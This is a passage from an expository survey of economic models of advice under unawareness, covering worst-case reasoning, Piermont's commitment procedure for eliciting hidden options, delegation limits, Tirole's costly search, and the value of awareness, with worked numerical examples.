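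Carroll's guarantee fails if the worker can gain a lot from actions that hurt the employer, such as stealing the output. The investor faces a similar problem if she pays the broker a commission. In the first example, she gets 3 and he gets 2 if he keeps quiet about exchange rates, compared with 5 and 1 if he explains them. If she also offers him a share of her returns, he gains by explaining only if that share is more than half. But then she keeps less than 2.5, which is worse than the 3 she gets if she offers no share and he keeps quiet.

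### Precaution with a way out

Public debate about worst cases often concerns the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against threats that science has not fully established. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) defends it as a rule of thumb for people who know that their model of a problem is incomplete. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks will make poorly understood projects look better than they are, and the principle can offset this bias.

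Their strong version applies only when there is a secure option, such as keeping things as they are, whose results the decision maker believes she understands. She then rejects any plan that past experience suggests could bring an unpleasant surprise. A weaker version lets her go ahead if the plan includes a fallback that limits the damage.

Suppose a regulator is considering projects that look worth 8 each. Half of them have a serious hazard that she has never thought of, which makes them worth −10. For a cost of 1, she can order a study that reveals any such hazard before she decides. If she approves every project without a study, she loses 1 per project on average. If she follows the strong version and rejects them all, she gets 0. The strong version also rules out the study, because a study that ends in rejection leaves her with −1 instead of 0. The weaker version allows the study, and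 she gains 3 per project on average.

The regulator can't calculate these averages, because she doesn't know how many projects have hidden hazards. But ordering studies is better than approving everything if more than 10% of projects have them, and better than rejecting everything if fewer than 87.5% do. If she knows the share is between those two figures, she doesn't need a more precise estimate.

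Grant and Quiggin suggest that in regulation, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the project. If the developer can convince the regulator that every relevant possibility has been considered, the regulator can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. But even an honest developer may be unable to prove this, just as a seller can't prove that his goods have no further defects. A fallback is easier to provide. For example, a buyer who can return a machine within a year has some protection against a defect that neither side can name, as long as it shows up in time.

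### Good surprises and unsafe alternatives

The maxmin rule ignores the possibility that the unknown will turn out well. This matters in scientific research, where people hope for discoveries they can't describe in advance. In their paper on inductive reasoning, Grant and Quiggin consider a funder who can pay for either a development project with well-understood results or a research project that looks less valuable. Under their proposed rule, which favors the unknown, the funder picks the most promising research project unless it looks worse than the development project by more than a set amount. This works if unexpected discoveries are worth more than that amount on average and tend to be larger for projects that look better at the start.

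Another response is to give some weight to the best outcome as well as the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a rule from 1951 that scores each option by a weighted average of the two, without using probabilities. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the worst outcome gets all the weight. If the saver considers only good and bad years, she chooses the fund over the bond when she gives the best outcome a weight above 29%.

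*Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind* (Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant, 2003) combines ordinary probabilities with extra weight on the best and worst outcomes, and Alon's formula is a special case of its model. These rules avoid the charge of one-sided pessimism, but they also make the receiver sensitive to unlikely large gains, which an advisor can choose to mention.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Inaction carries risks too, so a strict precautionary principle forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between." A patient who refuses an operation because it might have unknown complications still has the illness, which may also develop in ways nobody has described to her. Grant and Quiggin accept that the principle makes no sense without a secure option, and they limit it to choices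 between an option whose consequences are well understood and one whose consequences are not. The patient might face such a choice if doctors had followed thousands of untreated cases but only a few operations. If both courses are equally unfamiliar, caution gives her no reason to prefer either.

### Frightening a cautious client

A selective advisor can exploit worst-case reasoning by telling the receiver about something alarming. Suppose the saver has not added a placeholder and plans to buy the bond, but her advisor earns a commission on deposits. He truthfully tells her about a kind of market crash that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would wipe out both the bond and the fund. The worst payoff from either one is now 0, so she switches to the deposit, which pays 2.

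The crash reduces the bond's average value only from 3.5 to about 3.497, so switching lowers her average payoff by about 1.5. Her choice stays the same even if the advisor tells her how unlikely the crash is, because the maxmin rule doesn't use probabilities. He also doesn't have to mention that the bank might fail.

Alon's rule is harder to exploit in this way. A saver who gave the unforeseen event a weight of 20% would have chosen the fund to begin with. After hearing about the crash, she would value the fund at about 4, which is still twice what the deposit pays. She would move to the deposit only if she gave the unforeseen event a weight of about 60% or more.

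A maxmin saver can protect herself by assuming from the start that any option might pay 0 for a reason she has not thought of. News of the crash then changes nothing, because she has already allowed for an outcome that bad. But this assumption ties all three options at 0, so she needs another way to choose between them. If she breaks the tie by average value in the cases she knows about, she chooses the fund, as she would have without any worst-case reasoning. She could instead limit in advance how she will respond to news, as Piermont's cautious decision maker does.

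Carroll's employer does not have this problem. Her guarantee already allows for every bad action the worker might have, so hearing about one cannot lower it, while hearing about a good action can raise the guarantee by increasing what he could earn from the actions she knows about. He might still mention only the actions that would lead her to offer him a larger share.

The saver could also ask why her advisor brought up the crash. His commission explains it, but what he said is still true, and the maxmin rule doesn't depend on who said it or why. She can apply the rule without any beliefs about his motives, but it also gives her no way to use what she knows about them.

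### How people respond when something may be missing

Experiments can partly answer whether people become more cautious after learning that they have overlooked something. In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2015), Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov had more than 500 participants make 32 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. For the first 16 choices, some participants had incomplete information about both the possible prizes and their probabilities. In the last 16, which were the same for everyone, these participants chose lotteries with widely varying prizes less often than the others.

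Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected to find something similar but did not. Their 437 participants also chose between a lottery and sure payments, in three rounds of 16 choices. The first and last rounds were identical, with nothing hidden. In the middle round, one group saw all five prizes of a new lottery and their relative likelihoods. Another group saw only the prizes of $14, $20 and $25 and had no warning that the lottery could also pay $0 or $8. If one of those two prizes came up, a message beginning "Surprise!" appeared on the screen. Two more groups saw question marks in place of the hidden prizes, but only one of these groups could tell how many prizes were hidden. A fifth group saw all the prizes but not how likely the two lowest were.

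None of this had a significant overall effect on how participants valued the original lottery in the last round. Ma and Schipper call their test weak because they used only one lottery for the comparison and the surprises involved small amounts of money that participants could not lose. They also suggest that participants in Mengel and colleagues' earlier experiment may have suspected that some prizes were still hidden, because the first lotteries had seven prizes and the later ones had two. That suspicion would explain the earlier result without a general increase in risk aversion.

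Later evidence fits this explanation. Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, used a puzzle whose solutions were hard to find but easy to check, so participants discovered for themselves that they had missed some. This discovery alone did not make them more cautious about a bet. But participants who had missed more took less risk when the bet was described in terms of the puzzle than when it was described neutrally. The researchers registered an online version in 2019 as *Unawareness and risk*. In that version, the bet was an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it, and the neutral description was a coin flip.

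A client who has learned to be wary of gaps in one setting may therefore be less wary in another. This would spare her some needless caution, but it might also let an advisor avoid her suspicion by describing a risky product in terms that don't remind her of past surprises.

People also use worst-case reasoning to choose between competing explanations. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) studies people who receive conflicting accounts of how the same variables are connected. In an earlier design, participants chose between two or three advisors, each with a different interpretation. In a 2024 version of the study, participants took three main approaches: following the account that promised the most, choosing cautiously, and checking which account fitted the data.

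In the newest version of their paper, Ambuehl and Thysen report that most people choose cautiously by focusing on worst-case outcomes, even when the stakes are three times as high. Theories of competing narratives usually assume instead that people adopt whichever account promises the best result. Some people do appear to choose this way, but they may have failed to work out what each account implied for their payoffs. Participants saw all the accounts, so the experiment does not show how people treat an explanation nobody has given them. It does suggest that an advisor may gain more by making the alternatives look dangerous than by overpraising his own product.

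## Rules the receiver can commit to before hearing the advice

Worst-case reasoning can protect an investor from some bad outcomes, but it gives her broker no reason to mention exchange rates. In the first broker example, he keeps quiet because if he explained them, she would switch to a plan that pays him 1 instead of 2. She can get him to explain them by committing beforehand not to respond by choosing a plan that pays him less.

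### A promise that does not name the missing possibility

Piermont proposes that the investor commit to the second asset at once and replace it with another plan only if the broker agrees. The broker then risks nothing by explaining exchange rates, because he can always insist on the second asset and collect his payoff of 2. Once he has explained them, the investor looks for the best plan for her among those he would accept.

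She has nine plans, since she can pick any of the three assets for each of the two exchange rates. The table shows the average payoffs from the four that matter here.

| Plan | Investor | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Second asset whatever the rate | 3 | 2 |
| First asset if the rate is favorable, second if not | 5 | 1 |
| Third asset if the rate is favorable, second if not | 4 | 3 |
| Third asset whatever the rate | 1 | 4 |

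She would like the plan worth 5, but he would refuse it because it pays him less than 2. The best plan he would accept uses the third asset when the rate is favorable and the second when it is not. It gives her 4 and him 3, so each of them gains 1 from his explanation. (The text of Piermont's 2024 version names a different plan, with the first asset when the rate is favorable and the third when it is not. By the paper's own payoffs, that plan gives each of them 2, which is less than the investor starts with.)

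An investor who had known about exchange rates all along would have taken 5 and left the broker with 1. *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, uses the term "awareness rent" for the extra payoff an expert gets from controlling what the other person becomes aware of. Here the broker's rent is 2, and the investor ends up with 1 less.

The promise works even though the investor cannot say what she hopes to hear. She could not have offered him the final plan in advance, because the offer would have had to mention exchange rates. Her promise refers only to an asset she already knows and to his consent. In 1999, Maskin and Tirole suggested another way around this obstacle, writing contracts about payoffs instead of the events that produce them. Piermont points out that their argument requires people to be able to pay each other freely and assign probabilities to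 the possible payoffs. Assigning those probabilities is hard for someone who doesn't know what she is missing.

Legally, the investor needs only a binding contract that the two sides can renegotiate if both want to. An investor who suspects she is unaware of something has a reason to sign it before talking to her broker, though an unsuspecting investor who happened to do so would get the same protection.

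### The procedure, round by round

Piermont defines a person's type as the set of plans that person can express. At the start, the investor can express three plans, each of which uses a single asset whatever the exchange rate. The broker can express all nine. Because he can pretend to know fewer, the investor never knows whether the broker has revealed every plan he can express.

In the 2024 version, the procedure has three steps:

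1. The investor makes clear which plans she can express and proposes one of them.
2. The broker reveals something new or stays silent. If he stays silent, the latest plan he has accepted takes effect, or her first proposal if there has been no other.
3. If he has revealed something, she proposes another plan, which may use what she has just learned. If he rejects it, the previous plan takes effect and the procedure ends. If he accepts it, it replaces the previous plan and they return to the second step.

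The latest version, from 2025, describes a simpler form in which Piermont's decision maker adds options to a shortlist after each revelation. When the expert has nothing new to reveal, the expert picks an option from the list. This helps an investor who doesn't know what commissions her broker earns. If she adds only plans she prefers to everything already on the list, she will do at least as well as with her first choice, whichever plan he picks.

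The second broker example, in which the investor has not heard of the second asset either, shows why she should let the broker speak more than once. She starts by committing to the first asset. If he told her everything at once, she would propose the plan worth 5 to her and 1 to him, and he would accept because the first asset pays him nothing.

But he does better by mentioning only the second asset, which gives her 3 and him 2. Without a commitment from her, he would stop there. Her commitment guarantees him at least 2 from then on, so he also explains exchange rates, and they end up with 4 and 3, as in the first example. If the procedure allowed only one revelation, he would use it on the second asset and she would never hear about exchange rates.

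The broker gets 3 by revealing things in this order, instead of the 1 he would get by telling the investor everything at once. The investor gets 4 instead of 5. She can hardly object at any point, because each new plan is better for her than the last.

An expert can stall in this way even if the decision maker has heard of every available action. Piermont gives an example with three equally likely states that the decision maker cannot at first tell apart. If the expert reveals nothing, the decision maker gets 2 and the expert gets 1. Revealing all three states at once would give them 3 and 1.33. The expert instead first explains how one state differs from the other two, which gives them 2.33 and 1.67, and then how those two differ from each other, which gives them 2.67 and 2.

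### Why a weaker promise is not enough

Piermont proves that any outcome people can reach through voluntary disclosure, they can also reach through this procedure. The proof treats an arrangement between the two sides as a rule *f* that assigns a final plan *f*(*t*) to each type of expert *t*. An expert who can express everything that type *t*′ can express, and perhaps more, is able to pose as that type. The rule therefore has to satisfy

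*V*(*f*(*t*′)) ≤ *V*(*f*(*t*)) whenever *t*′ is contained in *t*,

where *V* is the value of a plan to the expert. In other words, knowing more must never leave him worse off. An investor who simply does what is best for herself after hearing the advice breaks this condition. A broker who knows nothing about exchange rates gets 2 from her, while one who knows about them and says so gets 1.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that after each revelation the investor proposes the plan that the rule assigns to an expert who knows exactly what the broker has revealed so far. The broker then gets at least as much by revealing everything as by stopping at any earlier point. The investor only has to know how she would respond to each new plan once she could see what it was worth to both of them. She doesn't have to describe the rule to him in advance, which would be impossible.

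A small gap remains when the broker is indifferent. If a new plan would help the investor but leave the broker's payoff unchanged, the broker neither gains nor loses by mentioning it. Piermont shows that the investor can be certain of the outcome only if a better-informed broker does strictly better whenever his knowledge changes the plan.

Piermont also reads the theorem as an impossibility result, because it implies that a decision maker who cannot commit credibly cannot be sure of hearing everything. For example, a politician drafting an environmental law might ask a scientist what could happen as the climate warms. The scientist wants strict rules in all circumstances, but explaining some of the possibilities would let the politician relax the rules in certain cases without tightening them in others. The politician could promise to let the scientist choose which draft becomes law, but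 the scientist would have little reason to believe the promise.

People without this power may still learn a good deal, as the investor in the second example does about the second asset. An advisor who wants the same things as his client will tell her everything. But the politician cannot guarantee full disclosure from an advisor whose aims differ from his own, and he may not know in advance whether the scientist would like him to hear about the missing possibilities.

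### Whether to hold something back

The investor might try to reduce the broker's rent by starting with a worse offer. Suppose in the first example she commits to the first asset, although she knows the second is worth more to her. The first asset pays the broker nothing, so if he can explain exchange rates, he will do so to get 1, and she will end up with 5 instead of 4. If he has nothing to explain, she will end up with 2 instead of 3.

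She can therefore expect to gain from the worse offer only if she thinks he more likely than not knows something of this kind, and she has no good way to judge that. Piermont considers a cautious investor who judges each way of running the procedure by its worst outcome. He proves that in every round she should propose the plan that is best for her at that point among those the broker would accept, as if the broker had nothing more to reveal.

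The reason is that she never has to propose a plan worse for her than the previous one, so her payoff never falls as the procedure goes on. In the worst case, the broker has already told her everything, and choosing the best plan available now makes that case as good as it can be. Piermont calls such strategies "greedy" in the 2025 version.

An investor who follows this advice is aware of her unawareness, but in each round she proposes what an investor who thought she knew everything would propose under the same constraint. Her suspicion affects only whether she is willing to give the broker a veto and to keep asking after he has told her something useful. She does not need to assign a probability or a value to "something else", so she avoids the difficulty that arises in models with placeholders.

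Another weakness of the worse offer is that it works as a threat only if the receiver convinces the broker that she would stick to it. If he stays silent, both of them would rather switch from the first asset, which gives them 2 and 0, to the second, which gives them 3 and 2. A broker who expects her to switch will keep quiet about exchange rates and wait.

The investor could not do better than the greedy procedure by handing the decision to a neutral third party with unlimited power to enforce agreements, provided that party meets Piermont's three conditions. It must leave her no worse off than if she had acted alone, give both sides reason to reveal what they know, and never choose a plan when another would help one side without hurting the other. In both broker examples, the only outcome that meets these conditions is a payoff of 4 for the investor and 3 for the broker.

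The investor would choose differently if caution meant limiting her regret, the difference between what she gets and what she could have got had she known everything. If she starts with the second asset, her regret is 0 when the broker has nothing to add and 1 when he explains exchange rates, since she gets 4 instead of 5. If she starts with the first asset, these values are reversed. Tossing a coin to choose between the assets would limit her expected regret to 0.5 in either case, provided she could stick to the result.

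Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, derive a rule that a principal can commit to in advance when her agent knows which projects are available and chooses which to propose. If he proposes a single project, she accepts it for certain when it is valuable enough to her. Otherwise, the more he stands to gain from it, the less likely she is to accept it.

An invented example shows why. One project is worth 5 to the principal and 10 to the agent, and another is worth 9 to her and 6 to him. If she accepts whatever he proposes, he proposes the first whenever both are available, and she misses out on 4. If she accepts the first slightly less than 60% of the time and always accepts the second, he does better by proposing the second when both are available. When only the first project exists, she sometimes rejects it and loses about 2 on average, but her greatest regret still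 falls from 4 to about 2.

The principal can apply such a rule to projects she has never thought of, because it depends only on a project's value to each side. But she has to be able to judge those values once the advisor proposes a project, and to reject a good project when the rule requires it.

### When the promise does not help

Piermont assumes that a revelation does not change the value of any plan the decision maker could already express. The assumption fits the exchange-rate example, where the investor's estimates were correct on average before she heard about exchange rates, but not the example of the firm's buyer, who has overlooked a lawsuit.

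Suppose she values a share at $110 and commits to buying it for $105 unless the owner agrees to a different deal. He then tells her about the lawsuit, which has an even chance of taking $20 off the share's value. The share is now worth $100 to her, but he can hold her to the price, so he loses nothing by telling her and she can't act on the information. If she kept the right to cancel, she could act on it, but he would have a reason to withhold it. This kind of commitment helps her find out about better plans, but not about flaws in the plan she has committed to.

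Another difficulty arises when each side has thought of an option the other has not. In Piermont's example, doing nothing gives both sides 0. The decision maker has thought of an option worth 1 to her and 2 to the expert, and the expert has thought of one worth 2 to her and 1 to him. If the rule selects her option when both are revealed, she does better to hide it, because they will then use his and she will get 2. If the rule selects his, he has the same reason to hide it.

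No arrangement can therefore guarantee that both speak up and always make good use of what they reveal. The procedure could give the broker a larger share of the gains because only he had anything to reveal. Clients often know things about their own circumstances that would never occur to an advisor, so this problem may be common.

Some of the drawbacks shrink if the two sides can pay each other. Piermont notes that Pram and Schipper study this case and likewise find that people reveal what they know in stages and that commitment is important. If the payoffs in the broker example were sums of money, the investor could propose the plan worth 4 to her and 3 to the broker and ask him to give back almost 1 from his commission. She would get nearly 5 and he would get slightly more than 2, which he would accept. In work by Herweg and Schmidt, which Piermont also describes, competition between sellers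 instead gives them a reason to report design flaws that the buyer may have overlooked.

### Setting limits on what an agent may choose

Many receivers set limits and leave the final decision to an agent, who will know more when it is time to decide. Setting limits is also a form of commitment, but the agent can influence them through what he mentions before the receiver sets them.

In *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study an agent who knows of more options than his principal and will later learn which is best. Suppose a company lets an engineer choose a machine. The best price for the company is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the engineer will find out what it is. He always wants to spend $20,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the price paid and its preferred price.

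If the company knows that machines exist at every price, it does best to let him spend up to $80,000. He will then reach the limit whenever the best price is above $60,000, and in those cases the best price averages $80,000.

Now suppose the company has never heard of any machine priced between $70,000 and $88,000, and the engineer doesn't mention any. If the company allows the $88,000 machine, he will prefer it to the $70,000 one whenever the best price is above $59,000. In those cases the best price averages $79,500, which is closer to $88,000 than to $70,000, so the company allows the $88,000 machine. The engineer gives up the models around the $80,000 limit to get one above it. Compared with that limit, his average loss falls by almost half and the company's rises by about 5%.

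He may still bring them up later. Suppose he learns that the best price for the company is $65,000, which means he would like to spend $85,000. He would otherwise buy the $88,000 machine, which the company has already permitted. If he now mentions a model that costs $85,000, he gets what he wants and the company saves $3,000. Auster and Pavoni find that this later communication works better when the principal is unaware of some options, because she infers less from each proposal and accepts more of them.

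Like Piermont's broker, the engineer speaks freely once he has something to fall back on. But the company agreed to his fallback only because he had kept quiet about the alternatives. Similarly, the broker in the second example mentions the second asset first, to guarantee himself 2 before he explains exchange rates. A receiver who plans to commit herself should therefore do so before the advisor starts to talk, though even then the advisor can raise his guarantee step by step.

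The principal in Auster and Pavoni's model assumes she has heard of every option. If the company in the example suspected that it hadn't, it could set the limit by price instead of by model and let the engineer buy any machine that costs up to $80,000, including ones the company has never heard of. If the missing models exist, the company does as well as it would with full awareness. If they don't, it has ruled out the $88,000 machine needlessly, and it loses less than half of what the price limit would have saved if the missing models existed. The price limit is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that it has missed such models.

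This remedy depends on the company already understanding the scale of prices, much as the buyer in Francetich and Schipper's model could imagine a cost of $1 without knowing the reason for it. A price limit would not help if the engineer were hiding a different kind of possibility, such as sharing a machine with another firm.

The investor in Lei and Zhao's model has overlooked economic conditions rather than options. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why their expert tells better-informed investors more. An investor decides which percentages of her savings an expert may put into shares. He always wants 20 points more than is best for her, and losses again grow with the square of the distance. She has considered only normal growth, when 30% is best for her and he wants 50%.

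She allows 30%. She can also allow anything above 70%, because in normal growth the expert wants 50% and would choose 30% over anything further away. As far as she can see, allowing these aggressive options does her no harm. But he knows of two other conditions, a boom in which 74% would be best for her and a recovery in which 80% would be. Her rules let him choose his preferred figures, 94% in the boom and 100% in the recovery, so he doesn't tell her about either condition.

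An investor who already knows about booms would allow 30% and 74%, and nothing higher, because the expert would take a higher figure in a boom. In a recovery, the expert would then have to settle for 74%. If he tells her about recoveries, and she thinks the three conditions are equally likely, she replaces 74% with 77% as a compromise between the boom and the recovery. The new figure is closer to what he wants in both conditions, so he tells her.

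An investor who suspected a gap in her awareness, unlike the investor in Lei and Zhao's model, could refuse to allow any option she saw no use for. If the investor who knows only about normal growth allowed only 30%, the expert would have to give her a reason to allow more. He would tell her about recoveries, and she would add 80%. He would still not mention booms, because if he did, she would reduce the 80% to 77%. At 80%, she would be 6 points above her best level in a boom and exactly at it in a recovery, instead of 20 points too high in both.

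The saver's stricter rule works only if the expert can explain the new condition before she has to set the limits. If he first learns about booms when one arrives, and she cannot change the rules in time, he has to keep 30% of her savings in shares when 74% would be best. That is 44 percentage points too low, whereas the looser rule would have left her 20 points too high.

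## What the defense costs when the advice is good

The saver who allowed only 30% in shares did badly in the boom, although her expert had hidden nothing from her. Every defense carries this risk, because the receiver must choose it before she knows whether her advisor is selective. How much she loses by defending herself depends largely on how often a silent advisor is hiding something.

### How much suspicion pays

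An invented example compares three ways of treating silence. A buyer estimates the value of a good whose seller has mentioned no defect. Let *p* be the probability that the good has an undisclosed defect, and *d* the amount by which that defect would lower its value. The buyer's loss is the square of the error in her estimate. Squared error suits decisions about how much to buy, where large mistakes do disproportionately more harm than small ones.

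A trusting buyer assumes that there is no defect, so her average loss is *pd*². A worst-case buyer always assumes that there is one and loses (1 − *p*)*d*². A calibrated buyer lowers her estimate by *pd*, the average amount that silence conceals. Her estimate is too high by (1 − *p*)*d* if there is a defect and too low by *pd* if there isn't, so her average loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)²*d*² + (1 − *p*)*p*²*d*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

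In the earlier hidden-defect example, *p* was 0.25 and *d* was 2. The table shows the losses for that case and three others with the same *d*.

| *p* | Trusting | Worst-case | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Blanket suspicion does worse than trust unless *p* is more than one half. When hidden defects are rare, even perfectly calibrated suspicion gains the buyer almost nothing.

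She doesn't know the right markdown, *pd*, but a rough guess is enough. If she lowers her estimate by some other amount *x*, her loss rises by (*x* − *pd*)². She therefore does better than a trusting buyer, who makes no markdown, if hers is less than 2*pd*, which is 1 in the hidden-defect example, and worse if it is more.

### Unequal mistakes and sellers who adapt

The answer changes if overestimating the good's value causes *k* times the loss of underestimating it by the same amount. The trusting buyer then loses *kpd*², and the worst-case buyer does better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 9, this threshold is 10%, and in the hidden-defect example the trusting buyer would lose 9 and the worst-case buyer 3. The best markdown would then be 1.5 instead of 0.5, with a loss of 2.25.

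A patient might reason this way about a drug for a minor complaint, where an overlooked side effect could do much more harm than going without. For a patient with a fatal illness, refusing a good treatment may do more harm than accepting a bad one. If it does three times as much, *k* is one third and the threshold rises to 75%.

The probability *p* also depends on how sellers respond to her rule. In the hidden-defect example, a worst-case buyer loses 4 on each of the six sellers with nothing to disclose, while a trusting buyer loses 4 on each of the two concealers. If the six could prove their goods were sound, the worst-case buyer would lose nothing. A buyer who suspects every seller therefore loses little when honest sellers can easily prove their honesty, but a lot when she fears a defect that nobody can name.

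### Good proposals turned down

A client often has to accept or reject a proposal as a whole. Suppose each proposal is worth 2 to her if it is sound and −6 if it has a hidden catch. She should accept if

2(1 − *p*) > 6*p*,

which means that *p* is below one quarter. If one proposal in ten has a catch, accepting all ten gains her 12 in total. Rejecting them all saves her one loss of 6 but gives up nine gains of 2. She may never notice, because a proposal she rejected leaves no record of what it would have earned her.

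Her suspicion can also drive away honest advisors. Suppose ten advisors each make her one proposal, which takes effort worth 0.5 to prepare. Nine are honest and value her acceptance at 1, while the tenth hides a catch and earns a commission of 5 if she accepts. If she accepts only 40% of proposals, an honest advisor expects to get 0.4, which is less than the effort is worth, and stops making them. The tenth expects 2 and continues. Every proposal she then receives has a catch, which seems to justify her suspicion.

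A binding promise like the one in Piermont's procedure would give advisors more reason to speak, at the price of an awareness rent.

### Searching for the catch

A suspicious buyer can also look for the problem herself, by thinking harder or by paying lawyers and consultants. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, studies a buyer and seller who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They can trade a standard design, but they know that a design they cannot yet describe may suit the buyer better. If she discovers the better design only after delivery, the seller can charge her for the change, which economists call a hold-up.

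In this example with invented numbers, a good costs 40 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer if the design is right. There is a 50% chance that the standard design is wrong, in which case the good is worth only 60 to her until the seller modifies it. The modification costs him nothing. They split all gains equally, so he charges her 20 for the modification.

If neither side investigates, they agree on a price of 60. The seller would want 70 for a design they both knew was right, but he accepts 10 less because he expects to earn 10 on average from modifications. Each side ends up with 30.

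Now suppose the buyer can investigate before signing, at a cost of 2. If the standard design is wrong, she has an even chance of finding the right one. If she finds it, she pays 70 for it instead of 60 plus another 20. If she finds nothing, she still pays 60 and has more reason to trust the standard design. Investigating raises her average payoff from 30 to 32.5 before the cost of 2, so she is better off investigating and does so.

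The seller can work this out too. When a buyer who has investigated still asks for the standard design, the chance that it is wrong has fallen from one half to one third. He therefore expects to earn less from modifications, so he raises the price to about 63. Her payoff falls back to 30, or 28 after paying for the investigation. Not investigating would leave her with even less, about 27, at the higher price. The seller still gets 30, and the buyer has spent 2 to find a problem that the seller could have fixed at no cost.

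In general, Tirole's buyer searches until the marginal cost of further search equals

ρ*a* + ρ(*h* − ρ̂σΔ).

Here ρ is the chance that the standard design is wrong, *a* is the cost of changing it late, and *h* is what the seller gains from the hold-up. The last term is the discount the seller has already given the buyer. It depends on his share σ of the gains, the harm Δ from the wrong design, and the chance ρ̂ that the design is wrong even though she has found nothing.

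Only the first part, ρ*a*, is a joint benefit. The rest is money that moves from one side to the other. She searches too much if late changes are cheap, as in the example. If they cost nearly as much as the harm they repair, she searches too little, because the seller gets part of the benefit.

The buyer's suspicion is still reasonable. Tirole finds that she searches too much under the same condition that leads a seller to keep quiet about a problem he knows of. In the example, he would get 30 by explaining the problem and about 43 by saying nothing. An honest seller can't simply reassure her. In Zhao's (2009) model, which builds on Tirole's, the seller can announce which product is appropriate, but there is no equilibrium in which he always tells the truth. The buyer's search costs rise with the extent of mis-selling, at least while it is small.

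The buyer does best if she investigates and the seller believes she hasn't. She would then pay 60 and keep 30.5 after costs. Tirole concludes that a buyer should ideally be bright without seeming so.

Investigating can also prevent deals. Suppose the seller in the example could dictate the price. A buyer who had investigated and found nothing would pay up to about 87 for the standard design, while one who hadn't investigated would pay only 80, so he would have to guess which buyer he faced. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. About 5% of the time, he asks for 87 from a buyer who has not investigated, and she walks away from a deal worth 60 to the two of them.

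Finding a problem does not necessarily settle the buyer's doubts either, since the corrected design may have a flaw of its own. Tirole shows that a buyer who expects this searches less at each stage, because a discovery only leads to more searching. The final design is then more likely to be wrong. Long relationships reduce search effort, but competition between sellers does not necessarily do so.

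### The value of a partial answer

A defense may get an advisor to name a new possibility without the receiver learning whether it will happen. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, measures the benefit of becoming aware of a possibility separately from the benefit of learning whether it will happen.

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A farmer who prepares for only one kind of year earns $10,000 if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, while a farmer who prepares for both earns $8,000 either way. If she has never thought of dry years, she prepares only for wet ones and earns $5,000 on average. Once she is aware of both, she prepares for both and earns $8,000, so awareness is worth $3,000. With a perfect forecast she would earn $10,000 every year, so the forecast is worth a further $2,000.

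Quiggin proves that the two values always add up to the same amount, however well she can prepare for both kinds of year at once. If the most she could earn in both was $5,000, awareness of dry years would be worth nothing and the forecast $5,000. If she could earn $10,000 in both, it would be the other way round. With more than two states, the total is

Σ π(*s*)(1 − π(*s*)) *y*\*(*s*),

where π(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *y*\*(*s*) is the most she can earn in it. The formula assumes that a person who has thought of only one state is more likely to have thought of a common one, in proportion to its probability.

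A bare warning is therefore most valuable when the person warned can cheaply prepare for what it describes. The investor in the first broker example can't do this. If she learned that exchange rates mattered but could not find out the current one, she would still buy the second asset and expect 3. Her whole gain of 2 comes from checking the rate, which she would never have thought to do without the warning. Getting a broker to admit that "currencies can matter" is not worth much effort if he doesn't have to say more.

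Quiggin's farmer is never worse off for learning more, but other people can be. The employee who heard only about job experience was more likely to pay for a useless MBA than if the business school had told her nothing. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can do harm even when nobody selects it to mislead. The person in its model has correct probabilities for every event she is aware of and understands her options and their payoffs. But what she is aware of depends on the circumstances, so it carries information about them, which she misreads. For example, a buyer who hears about a feature only when it improves a product does not realize that never having heard of it is bad news. A buyer who suspected a gap in her awareness could make some allowance for this.

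In *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* (2016), Galanis finds that acting on a similarly misread signal can also prevent people from reaching some agreements to protect each other against losses. Some people end up better off and others worse off, depending on what each owned to begin with.

### Refusing to be argued with

Some receivers protect themselves by ignoring persuasive arguments altogether. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2013), defends this habit. As a young reader, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history obviously correct, then the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of these convincing arguments were wrong. Alexander decided to accept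 what professors of archaeology believed and stop weighing the arguments.

The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. After hearing a convincing argument for a claim, a person should multiply her odds that the claim is true by

P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false).

If false claims are as likely as true ones to come with a convincing argument, this ratio is 1, and someone who began with a probability of 10% should stay there. Even if true claims were twice as likely to come with one, she should only move to about 18%.

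This defense suits someone who suspects she is missing something but can't say what. The employee listening to the business school only needs to know that she is bad at telling sound arguments of this kind from unsound ones. She doesn't have to think of talent or any other hidden cause.

Someone who defends herself by ignoring arguments rejects true conclusions as readily as false ones. Alexander notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds "weird". People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to fall for terrorism or quack medicine, but Alexander thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. Ignoring arguments also favors whoever persuaded the person first. If a client already buys the asset her broker prefers, he would be happy for her to ignore every argument against it.

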